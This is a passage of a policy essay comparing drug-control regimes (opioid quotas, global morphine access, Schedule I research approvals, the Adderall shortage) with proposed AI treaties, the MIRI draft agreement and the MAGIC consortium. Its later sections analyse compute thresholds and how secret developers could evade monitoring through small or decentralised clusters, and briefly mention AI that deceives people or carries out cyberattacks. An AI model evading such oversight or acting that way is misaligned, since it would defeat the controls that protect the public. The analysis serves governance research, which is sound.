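There is good evidence that companies shaped the law. The evidence that the law made the epidemic worse is much weaker, because suspensions had collapsed three years earlier and oxycodone quotas were already falling. Industry pressure may also have contributed to that collapse, as Rannazzisi believed, but the inspector general's findings suggest that cautious lawyers and poor cooperation inside the DEA contributed at least as much.

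### What the companies said

Manufacturers argued that they had produced no more than the DEA allowed. According to Medical Xpress (2019), some said in court filings that they had increased production because the DEA told them to. DEA officials replied, as the Press Herald reported, that the quotas had been set using the companies' own data and that the real problem was the companies' failure to prevent diversion.

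The companies were right that the DEA approved the quantities, but a quota is a ceiling that no one is obliged to fill, and the companies had separate duties to guard against diversion. Each side treated the other's figure as evidence of medical need. The companies could cite the quota, which the DEA had based partly on the companies' sales.

Distributors argued instead that they delivered to DEA-registered pharmacies, which filled prescriptions from DEA-registered doctors. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia largely accepted this defence and ruled for the three big distributors, finding that doctors' good-faith prescribing had driven the volume. An appeals court revived the case in 2025. The defence is somewhat persuasive for shipments to an ordinary pharmacy whose orders grew slowly, but not for those to Kermit.

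### Lower quotas and new limits on pharmacies

The SUPPORT Act of October 2018 made the main change to the quota law. The DEA must now estimate how much fentanyl, hydrocodone, hydromorphone, oxycodone and oxymorphone people divert, and allow for it when setting quotas. Its estimates consider overdose deaths and warning signs in prescription records, such as a patient who visits several doctors or pays cash. Patients objected that people also change doctors when one retires and pay cash when they lose their insurance. The DEA replied that, in its experience, few legitimate prescriptions show these warning signs, but it gave no figures.

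Becker's Hospital Review's *DEA proposes to cut opioid production in half* reported that the first quotas proposed under the new law would put permitted production of those five drugs and morphine 53% below its 2016 level. The 2026 oxycodone quota is 67% below the 2013 peak. Anson's *‘Stop This Insanity’* counted the 2026 proposal as the tenth consecutive yearly cut for opioid painkillers. The DEA proposed its 2027 quotas in November 2026.

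Prescriptions were falling at the same time, by more than 36% between January 2017 and August 2019 according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). The quota was therefore still largely following demand, as it had when demand was rising.

Basing quotas on past sales can hurt patients. Wosińska and Graham, in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, point out that when a quota is too low, sales reflect what companies were allowed to make rather than what patients needed. If the DEA then bases the next quota on those sales, its estimate of need will be too low again. This reasoning is convincing where the quota limits sales, but it is disputed whether the oxycodone quota does. The DEA received 5,044 comments on its 2026 proposal, many from patients who had gone from one pharmacy to another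 to fill a prescription. It answered that the FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Anson noted, however, that the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists considered oxycodone to be in short supply.

The FDA did list shortages of injectable morphine, fentanyl and hydromorphone. The DEA said that injectable opioids take up less than 5% of the relevant quotas, so raising the national total would not usually help. That is plausible, since a factory fault can stop production even when plenty of quota is left. But the DEA also limits each company separately. If one manufacturer breaks down, a competitor needs a larger quota before it can fill the gap, and the DEA has often been slow to make these decisions. Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?* quotes a GAO finding that the DEA missed its deadlines for answering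 manufacturers every year from 2001 to 2014.

The court settlements added limits further down the chain. In 2021 the three big distributors and Johnson & Johnson, a manufacturer, agreed to pay up to $26 billion to states and local governments. The distributors also agreed to limit pharmacies' orders and to pool their data, so that a pharmacy could no longer hide large purchases by splitting them among suppliers. This would have exposed Sav-Rite. The agreement also gives a distributor a strong reason to refuse a doubtful order and little reason to fill it. Commenters told the DEA that some pharmacies now avoid ordering more, even for hospice patients, for fear of losing their supplier. The DEA answered that its quotas impose no limits on pharmacies. That is correct, but a pharmacy can still turn a patient away while the national quota is unfilled.

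In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, the economist Marta Wosinska traces such failures to the DEA's law enforcement mission and proposes that the FDA set the quotas instead. The FDA would probably pay more attention to shortages. But it approved OxyContin and was already supplying the DEA with estimates of medical need, so this change alone would not prevent another rise like that of 2002 to 2013.

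### Heroin and fentanyl

As prescription opioids became harder to get and misuse, many users turned to heroin. Nearly 80% of people who began using heroin in the 2000s had first misused a prescription opioid. But one national survey analysis found that fewer than 4% of people who misused painkillers started heroin within five years. Millions misused painkillers, so even this small share was a large number of new heroin users.

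The best evidence that tighter supply caused some of the shift comes from August 2010, when Purdue replaced the OxyContin tablet with one that was hard to crush. Alpert, Powell and Rosalie Pacula compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states where misuse had been highest, and they attributed as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths over the next few years to the new tablet. Evans, Lieber and Patrick Power found that each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented was offset by a heroin death.

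Wilson Compton and other government researchers disagreed in a 2016 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that heroin use had begun to rise before most of the restrictions, and that cheap, pure and widely available heroin was the more important cause. The two views are partly compatible, since people could switch to heroin only where dealers sold it. But the earlier start does not explain why heroin use rose most steeply in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common, so the new tablet probably caused a substantial part of the rise.

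The quota cuts cannot have started either change, because the first large cut came in 2017. Heroin deaths had risen sharply from about 2010, and illicit fentanyl had begun to spread around 2013. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General blurs this sequence by stating that opioid deaths grew by 71% a year from 2013 to 2017. Its own figures contradict this, because the death rate was 15 per 100,000 people in 2017, and growth of 71% a year would put the 2013 rate below 2, lower than the rate in 2000. The 71% is the growth rate for deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly illicit fentanyl, which no American production quota could limit.

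The cuts may still have harmed people who already depended on prescribed opioids. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied patients on stable, high doses and found 9.3 overdoses per 100 patients a year among those whose doctors reduced the dose, compared with 5.5 among the others. Doctors may have reduced the dose for patients they already thought at risk, which would exaggerate the difference. The study examined doctors' decisions, not quotas, but it suggests that timing matters. A firm ceiling in 2002 would have kept many people from becoming dependent, whereas by 2017 a lower ceiling also affected patients who could not easily stop, when dealers were selling fentanyl.

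## Morphine and research: permitted uses that the rules held back

The preamble to the Single Convention describes narcotics used as medicines as "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering", and calls for an adequate supply for that use. Article 9 requires the INCB to limit drugs to the amount needed for medicine and science, and to ensure that this amount is available. The treaty's enforcement powers mostly serve to limit supply. A country that imports too much morphine has the excess deducted from its next year's supply, but there is no comparable remedy for a country that imports almost none.

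In 2017 a commission set up by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, estimated that about 61 million people a year were living or dying with serious suffering that palliative care could relieve, more than 80% of them in developing countries. It also estimated that low-income countries received 0.1 tons of the roughly 299 tons of opioid painkillers distributed worldwide each year, measured as the equivalent amount of morphine.

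| Country | Income group | Opioids per patient in need, mg a year | Share of palliative need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | 55,704 | 3,150% |
| Mexico | Upper middle | 562 | 36% |
| China | Upper middle | 314 | 16% |
| India | Lower middle | 43 | 4% |
| Nigeria | Lower middle | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Uganda | Low | 53 | 11% |
| Haiti | Low | 5.3 | 0.8% |

The American share is far above 100% because the supply figure also includes opioids for surgery, injuries and chronic pain. The figure dates from 2010–13, when American doctors were prescribing far too many opioids, so it doesn't show how much other countries should use.

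The gap has lasted. In a 2023 report, *Left behind in pain*, WHO found that median morphine consumption in 2021, adjusted for population, was 63 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. The INCB (2026) reports that consumption of opioid painkillers is still heavily concentrated in North America and Europe.

### Why countries order so little morphine

The INCB rules out a shortage of raw material. It suggests that some governments file estimates below their medical needs, and says that wars and disasters can also cut off supplies.

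An estimate based on past use can be too low. Suppose a country used 10 kilograms of morphine last year because only three of its hospitals stock it. An official adds 10% for growth and files an estimate of 11 kilograms. The figure looks reasonable beside last year's, but it leaves out patients who live far from those three hospitals.

But a low estimate rarely stops a shipment by itself, since the government can file a supplementary estimate when orders rise. In most cases, a low estimate is probably more a result of low hospital demand than a cause of it. The INCB, which confirms the estimates, also has some reason to blame the governments that file them.

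Hospitals order little morphine for several reasons. When the INCB surveyed governments in the 2010s, they most often cited a lack of training among health workers, along with fear of addiction and limited money. Doctors who have never learned to use morphine do not order it. However, governments may have been reluctant to blame their own regulations.

Low profit also keeps morphine out of poor countries. A generic dose costs a few cents, but the importer still has to pay for licences, secure storage and separate paperwork for every shipment. A company may decide that a market is too small to justify the expense, or sell a more expensive opioid there instead. The Lancet commission calculated that meeting the world's entire morphine shortfall would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices available. The drug is therefore affordable, but getting it to patients is harder because it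 takes clinics and trained staff.

### Kerala and Uganda

India grows opium for the world's drug companies, but its patients were among those who lost access to morphine. A 1985 narcotics law, passed partly to carry out the drug treaties, set a minimum sentence of ten years for many offences. State rules could require a hospital to get several licences from different departments for each consignment, and one licence might expire before the next arrived. Many hospitals and pharmacies stopped stocking the drug. In a country of nearly a billion people, medical use of morphine fell by more than 90%, to 18 kilograms in 1997.

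The rules were strictest where the risk was small. By the Indian government's low estimate, farmers were diverting about 42 tons of opium a year, enough to make more than 200 times the morphine that the country's patients received.

In 1998 the central government asked the states to adopt a simpler rule. Kerala was among the first to do so, letting recognised palliative care centres stock oral morphine without the chain of licences. Rajagopal, Joranson and Gilson (2001) followed 1,723 outpatients who received oral morphine from a clinic in Calicut, Kerala, over two years and found no misuse or diversion. Rajagopal had helped to found the clinic, and the study could have missed small losses at home. Still, it is reasonable evidence that wider access did not lead to large-scale diversion.

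Uganda went further in changing who could prescribe morphine. Most districts had few doctors, so in 2004 the government allowed specially trained nurses and clinical officers to prescribe it. They use a cheap liquid that the charity Hospice Africa Uganda began making in the 1990s by mixing imported morphine powder with water, and the government pays for it. The liquid is bulky and weak, which makes it less attractive to dealers than concentrated tablets, and no large diversion has come to light. Uganda still met only 11% of its palliative need in the commission's figures, so it is a success mainly by comparison with its neighbours.

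Poverty and weak health systems probably explain most of the gap in access to morphine between rich and poor countries, since rich countries follow the same treaty and have plenty of it. But poverty cannot explain why Uganda met a larger share of its need than India or Nigeria, which had higher incomes, or why use in India collapsed as the country grew richer. National rules and government effort explain much of these differences.

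The treaty contributed indirectly. It required India to punish drug offences, allowed it to add stricter controls, and capped supply without setting a minimum. It did not require ten-year sentences for hospital staff or four licences for one box of tablets.

### Approvals for research on US Schedule I drugs

Research is the only lawful use of most drugs in US Schedule I. A study that gives such a drug to people usually needs these approvals:

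1. An ethics board reviews the study, and the researcher files an application with the FDA, which has 30 days to object.
2. The researcher applies to the DEA for a registration that covers the particular drug and study plan. The DEA sends the plan to the health department, which judges its scientific merit.
3. DEA investigators check the storage and security arrangements. Many states also require their own licence.
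4. The researcher buys the drug from a registered manufacturer, whose output must fit within the DEA's yearly quota, or obtains a permit to import it.

The federal registration fee is only a few hundred dollars a year, but delay and the price of research-grade drugs are much bigger burdens. Nora Volkow, who directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse, has told Congress that a new Schedule I registration can take more than a year. Britain has a similar top schedule, and researchers at Imperial College London who wanted to test psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, as a treatment for depression needed 32 months to get from a grant to their first patient. David Nutt, who worked on the trial, said each patient's dose cost £1,500 and should have cost about £30.

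An American trial of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder took even longer. The FDA cleared it in 2011, and it passed a separate federal review, required only for cannabis, in 2014. The DEA registered the researchers in 2016, and the first veteran received the drug in 2017. At the time, researchers could lawfully obtain cannabis from only one grower, the University of Mississippi, whose cannabis was often weaker than what state dispensaries sold.

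The results, published in 2021, showed that cannabis worked no better than a placebo. The trial had 80 participants, too few to settle the question. But by then doctors in many states had been recommending cannabis for the disorder for years, so the delay had also kept useful negative evidence from patients.

Congress eased some of these rules in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act, which also placed a class of fentanyl-like substances in US Schedule I. A scientist already registered to work with a Schedule I or II drug can now start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA. If an applicant has no such registration, the DEA has 45 days to approve the request or begin refusing it. This faster route covers studies with certain federal funding and those that have gone through the FDA's application process. The law also lets colleagues at one institution work under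 a single registration and reduces repeat inspections.

These changes should help established laboratories most. They do little to lower the price of the drug. A young researcher with an unusual idea and no federal grant may still have to use the slower route.

### The accepted-medical-use circle

A drug belongs in US Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use" and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Congress did not say what to do when a drug meets only some of these tests. In *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, Mikos gives the example of a drug whose abuse potential fits Schedule III and whose risk of dependence fits Schedule V, but which has no accepted medical use. The DEA holds that such a drug must go in Schedule I, because that is the only schedule for drugs without an accepted medical use.

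Whether a drug can leave Schedule I therefore depends on how medical use is defined. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, describes the DEA's five-part test, and a drug must pass every part. One part requires a known and reproducible chemistry, which the cannabis plant cannot have because strains differ. Another requires randomised controlled trials like those the FDA demands before it approves a medicine. But Schedule I status makes those trials slower and more expensive, so a drug can stay in Schedule I because its status makes the required evidence hard to collect.

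The DEA's view of abuse potential adds to the difficulty. According to Kreit, the agency has cited the large number of people who use marijuana as evidence that it has a high potential for abuse, although marijuana causes far fewer overdoses than heroin. Campaigners filed the first petition to reschedule marijuana in 1972, and it was finally refused 22 years later.

The DEA's standard of proof mainly holds back drugs without a commercial sponsor, so Mikos goes too far in considering it almost impossible for a drug already in Schedule I to meet. In 2018 the FDA approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from a purified cannabis compound, after ordinary controlled trials, and the DEA quickly moved it to Schedule V. A company paid for those trials because it could sell the product exclusively. Nobody has the same incentive to test a plant that anyone can grow.

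Psychedelic research shows that determined sponsors can run the trials. The American nonprofit MAPS began work on MDMA (ecstasy) in 1986. In its second large trial, published in 2023, 71% of patients given MDMA with therapy no longer had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 48% of those given a placebo with therapy. The FDA nevertheless declined to approve MDMA in 2024 and asked for another trial, partly because most participants could tell whether they had taken the drug.

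Compass Pathways, a drug company, reported in 2025 that a single dose of psilocybin lowered depression scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo, on a 60-point scale. Marijuana Moment reported that the DEA has raised its 2026 quotas for some psychedelics made for research, so the quota does not limit this work. It is hard to say how much scheduling contributed to the long wait, since stigma and the lack of patents also kept investors away.

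### Cannabis rescheduling in the United States

In 2023 the health department avoided this circularity by replacing the DEA's test of medical use. Under the new test, a drug qualifies if licensed practitioners have widespread experience with it under state law and its medical use has some credible scientific support. Marijuana passed, since more than 30,000 practitioners in 38 states had recommended it. The department advised moving it to US Schedule III, and in May 2024 the attorney general proposed the change.

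Mikos objects that the new test replaces one obstacle with another. Before practitioners can gain that experience, campaigners have to persuade voters in many states to allow a drug that federal law forbids. This took decades for marijuana, and few of the roughly 150 other drugs in Schedule I have comparable support. The test also rewards use outside the federal system, so accepting such evidence may encourage people to ignore the regulator's licences. But refusing it would mean ignoring what millions of patients and their doctors have learned.

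On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved two groups of products to US Schedule III at once: FDA-approved medicines containing marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence. It relied on a power to schedule drugs as the Single Convention requires, which let it skip the usual findings and hearing. This was an odd power to use, because the treaty does not require any country to relax its controls on cannabis. The department argued that several US schedules would satisfy the treaty and that the attorney general could choose among them.

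The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains how the order complies with the treaty. Imports and exports still need permits, the DEA still sets marijuana production quotas, and the government must formally buy the harvest and sell it back at a nominal price. Unlicensed marijuana stays in US Schedule I, and recreational use remains a federal crime.

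The most useful change for scientists is that they can now obtain marijuana from state-licensed suppliers without breaking federal law, and study the products patients actually use. The special registration rules for marijuana research still apply, which may limit the benefit.

A separate proceeding will decide whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III. Hearings began on 29 June 2026, but Judge Derek Julius paused the case at the end of September because of a new GAO report on drug scheduling. According to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), the FDA had told the auditors that its two-part test was never meant to be the standard. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) noted that the report made no finding about cannabis and that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all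 84 cases that reached a final decision.

In October, Julius refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written arguments (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026), and the judge had not yet made a recommendation.

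### The stimulant shortage

Patients can also lose access to a medicine that doctors already prescribe to millions of people. In autumn 2022 American pharmacies began to run out of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Like oxycodone, it is in US Schedule II and has a production quota.

In a joint letter, the FDA and DEA (2023) blamed the stimulant shortage on a delay at one manufacturer, combined with record demand. Stimulant prescriptions had risen by 45.5% between 2012 and 2021. The agencies said manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their amphetamine quota in 2022 and could have made a billion more doses, though the DEA promised to review its quota process. Later that year, the DEA (2023) wrote that 17 of 18 manufacturers had promised to use their full quotas.

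Manufacturers, however, said the DEA had refused their requests for larger quotas, according to a letter Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the agency. More than a year into the shortage, the DEA had still not raised the national limit on amphetamine, according to Reason's *Adderall Shortage Led to 10 Percent Fewer Prescriptions Filled*.

Both accounts can be true. Imagine a national quota of 100 units, with 60 for factory A and 40 for factory B, when patients need 85. Factory A breaks down and makes only 30, while B makes its full 40. Together they have used 70% of the quota, and patients are 15 units short. B has idle machines but isn't allowed to run them, and A keeps its unused quota because low output this year could reduce its share next year.

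Brookings describes how the American rules produce this result. The DEA has generally taken the view that it cannot reassign a working company's unused quota without the company's consent, which is why the 2023 letter asked manufacturers to give up their unused quota. The DEA often grants a company only part of its allowance in January, so the company has to keep applying for more. If the DEA has already handed out the whole national quota, it must propose an increase and take public comments before anyone can make more.

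From 2021 to 2025, the DEA changed only 20 of 383 national quotas mid-year. Six of the changes were cuts, including four to essential medicines that had been in persistent shortage.

The shortage also spread to other stimulants as doctors switched patients to them, because their quotas assumed stable demand. Generic versions of one substitute, Vyvanse, became legal in August 2023, but stock limits were based on past sales, and the new manufacturers had hardly any. That year the DEA also cut the limits for most manufacturers from 50% of yearly outflow to 40% or less. It then tried allocating quotas quarterly, but gave up within months when delays threatened the supply of morphine to hospitals.

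Quotas are still unlikely to have started the shortage. Britain, which has no binding national production quotas, also ran short of ADHD medicines in 2023, including guanfacine, which is not a controlled drug. The comparison is imperfect because Britain imports some of its medicines and American quotas cover exports. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Role in Addressing the Adderall Drug Shortage* adds that low profits had left few manufacturers in the market. Most likely, a factory problem and rising demand caused the shortage, and the quota system prolonged it. In an earlier shortage, in 2011 and 2012, the DEA did eventually raise the amphetamine quota after pressure from patients and legislators, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

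### Signs that a permitted use is going short

A regulator can detect undersupply only if it estimates need separately from past use. The Lancet commission did this by starting with the number of people who had painful illnesses. The INCB's rougher method treats consumption of opioid painkillers below 200 standard daily doses per million people per day as inadequate, and below 100 as very inadequate. These thresholds carry no penalty, but they identify countries whose low estimates would otherwise look normal.

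Unused quota is ambiguous, but if patients or researchers are also waiting, officials should suspect that the quota went to the wrong holders or arrived too late. They can check by comparing each holder's spare capacity with its remaining quota. They can also publish how long applications take from the first request to the start of work, since each approving office can meet its own deadline while the whole process takes six years.

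If the only successful applicants are companies with an exclusive product to sell, the rules are probably screening out valuable work that has no rich sponsor. Heavy use outside the licensed system is another warning sign. By the time the health department counted 30,000 practitioners recommending marijuana under state law, the federal research route had failed to meet the demand for evidence about it.

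Reports of low diversion are hard to interpret without knowing the quantity supplied. Indian hospitals had almost no morphine in 1997, so little could have been diverted from them. Officials have a reason to be content with such a record, because Congress publicly blamed the DEA for setting opioid quotas too high, but officials seldom face a scandal when patients never receive a drug.

The hardest loss to measure is research that nobody proposes, because a scientist who expects a two-year wait may choose another subject and never appear in the regulator's figures. A body that licensed AI safety research would have the same problem, so it would need to survey laboratories that had not applied as well as those that had.

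## Two treaty designs: approved exceptions and a single international laboratory

A treaty that bans AI development above a set limit but allows exceptions must specify who may exceed the limit, for what purpose and with whose consent. Two proposals differ sharply on these questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban large training runs but let an international technical body approve exceptions. In October 2023, three researchers proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory that would have the sole right to work above the limit.

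### What the MIRI draft allows

The United States and China would control the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would handle daily inspections and approvals.

Article IV sets three bands of training compute. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body authorises an exception. The threshold for the ban is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute.

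Suppose an Indian hospital group wants to train a model to read scans, using 5 × 10²² FLOP. Its government must first report the run to the technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the calculations. The body's staff examine the data under supervision because it includes patients' records. An American and a Chinese inspector go to the training site and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must approve in writing before training starts. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

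Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, and Article IV does not require a reason or set a deadline. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on superintelligence, instead treats 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, although the agency can extend the period. MIRI's rule is safer, but under it the hospital group could wait indefinitely, much as American scientists waited years to start a cannabis trial.

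The draft also covers existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had released the weights. Nobody can recall released weights, so the draft lets people keep running existing models but bans further training (post-training) that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

Letting existing models keep running seemed a small concession in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement is now more than a year old. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. An agreement signed today would leave such models running unless it also policed how people use them, which Scher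 and colleagues warn would require more invasive controls.

Article V requires any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners keep their chips, though some would have to move small clusters into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Governments must update their list of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so nobody can report a working chip as broken and use it elsewhere.

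The Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand approved uses a little. This limit is the closest the draft comes to a drug quota. It would restrict the total supply of computing power without setting how much of it the approved exceptions could use.

### Exceptions above the ban line

Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity its Director-General deems safe. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an exception can create a presumption of approval by the technical body. For a larger run, an exception can lift the ban, provided that the technical body oversees the work. The United States and China can each veto either kind of exception.

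The MIRI draft is therefore a ban with licensed exceptions, though it is described as a halt. A company could in principle get permission to train a driving system with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, because Article IV(4) sets no upper bound. The article also doesn't specify who may apply, how long an exception lasts, how the holder must guard the weights or whether the holder may sell the finished model. Annexes could add these rules. Without them, the Director-General would have much more discretion than a government has when it licenses a morphine factory under the Single Convention.

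It is also unclear whether an exception replaces the inspectors' approval. Article IV requires written consent from both inspectors for every run above 10²² FLOP, while Article IV(4) mentions a presumption of approval only from the technical body. Read literally, a medical developer with an exception would still need signatures from the US and Chinese inspectors. Either country could then block the project by vetoing the exception or, later, by having its inspector refuse the run.

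The treaty on the book's website requires a two-thirds vote for an exception from a council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If all members vote, an applicant needs the support of ten governments, but no single government can block the project. Under MIRI's draft, an exception stands unless the United States or China objects. The council vote probably suits small countries better, but MIRI's arrangement may be the only one that Washington and Beijing would sign, since neither is likely to let other states authorise large training runs against its wishes.

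A harder problem is how the Director-General could know that an activity is safe. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they limit it by FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The Director-General would have to make that prediction for each exception.

This may be manageable for a driving system, because the developer can restrict the training data to roads and vehicles, and inspectors can check it. Safety evaluations are harder. A researcher who wants to know whether larger general models are more likely to deceive people may need to train a larger general model, which is what the ban exists to prevent. The exception would also be easy to interpret too broadly, like "scientific purposes" in the drug treaties.

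### Unauthorised runs and forbidden research

Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court could apply that definition only after the event, so the draft requires the parties to presume that developers are trying to build superintelligence if they break the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the technical body. Nobody has to prove the developers' intentions or the model's abilities, just as a prosecutor need not show that unlicensed morphine harmed anyone.

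The presumption makes the ban enforceable, but it could have severe consequences for a minor breach. MIRI explains that Article XII lets states impose trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, take targeted cyber or military action if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. On a strict reading, the Indian hospital group would fall under the presumption if it began its scan-reading run without filing a report. Article II does not specify whether the group could rebut the presumption by showing that the model only reads scans. The group should be able to, at least for runs below the ban line. Above the line, a presumption that nobody can rebut is easier to defend, because a developer is unlikely to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by accident.

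Article VIII restricts research as well as training. It covers four kinds of work:

- better training methods that would move general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing power needed to build it
- ways of spreading training across many sites outside inspectors' view
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body classes each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers may carry out controlled activities under monitoring. States must stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities.

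Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is unavoidable here because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. They also think enforcement is feasible because so few people do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

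The boundary would be hard to draw for safety research. A scientist might look for a way to get the same performance from a much smaller model, because a smaller model is easier to understand. But the same discovery would let someone else train a more powerful model with the chips they already have. The draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental restricted discoveries. Even so, some scientists would probably avoid such subjects altogether, as some do with US Schedule I drugs.

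### How a fixed threshold weakens

The hardware limit should keep secret developers away from the ban line. One H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (989 TFLOP/s), so 16 can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Real training wastes some of this capacity. At 50% use, the cluster completes about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 6.84 × 10²⁰ a day:

*10²² ÷ (6.84 × 10²⁰) ≈ 15 days*

*10²⁴ ÷ (6.84 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1,460 days, or four years*

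Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast. Under either assumption, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could enter the approval band within weeks but would need years to reach the ban line.

The cluster limit protects the post-training ban less well. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or under two and a half with 8-bit arithmetic. Someone could therefore secretly retrain an openly released model past the legal limit without using a monitored site.

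These sums also treat the ability gained per FLOP as constant. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as researchers improve their methods. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit | Cluster limit that keeps the four-year delay |
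|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days | 0.07 |

After a little over four years, a developer could match the original banned model with less than 10²² FLOP, and would not have to report the run, get approval for it or use monitored chips. Officials could lower the cluster limit to compensate, but in the third year the limit would fall below the capacity of a single H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would start to cover home computers about a year later.

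The yearly rate is also only an average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Officials would have little warning of a similar advance.

Article VIII is supposed to slow this erosion. The threefold figure comes from years when researchers could work and publish freely, so progress under the agreement should be slower, but nobody knows by how much. If the restrictions reduced the rate to 1.5-fold a year, the same hundredfold fall would take about 11 years.

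Officials could also keep lowering the FLOP thresholds. The Director-General can lower them at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either power can block approval. If the two powers disagree, the threshold therefore returns to its earlier, higher level. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can act more easily because a majority can bind the states that voted against. Keep the Future Human, an online proposal for limits on AI, would let an agency lower its compute limit as algorithms improve and raise it for developers who can offer provable guarantees of safety.

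A secret developer might link many small clusters over the internet. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. But if a frontier run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of it is 10²⁴, which could still exceed a treaty's ban line if that line is low. The draft's ban on research into decentralised training and its controls on smuggled chips are therefore among its more important provisions.

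### One laboratory with the sole right

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold that MIRI's draft used two years later. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size at the time of MIRI's draft was equivalent to one about nine times larger in 2023, so the same threshold had become a much looser limit.

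Under the plan, states would sign a treaty and order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, which only MAGIC could carry out. The United States and China might lead, and membership would be open to every country. The laboratory would be in a neutral location, such as Singapore, which the paper gives as an example because it has technical expertise and good relations with both powers. The paper does not specify how member states would vote or who would appoint the director.

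MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023, such as GPT-4, and try to build provably safe versions. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems that could do much of the world's work would come later, if the laboratory judged them safe enough.

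All members would share the benefits. Scientific discoveries are easy to share because passing them on costs almost nothing. Profits from automating work are much harder to share, and the paper says members should distribute them equitably but gives no formula.

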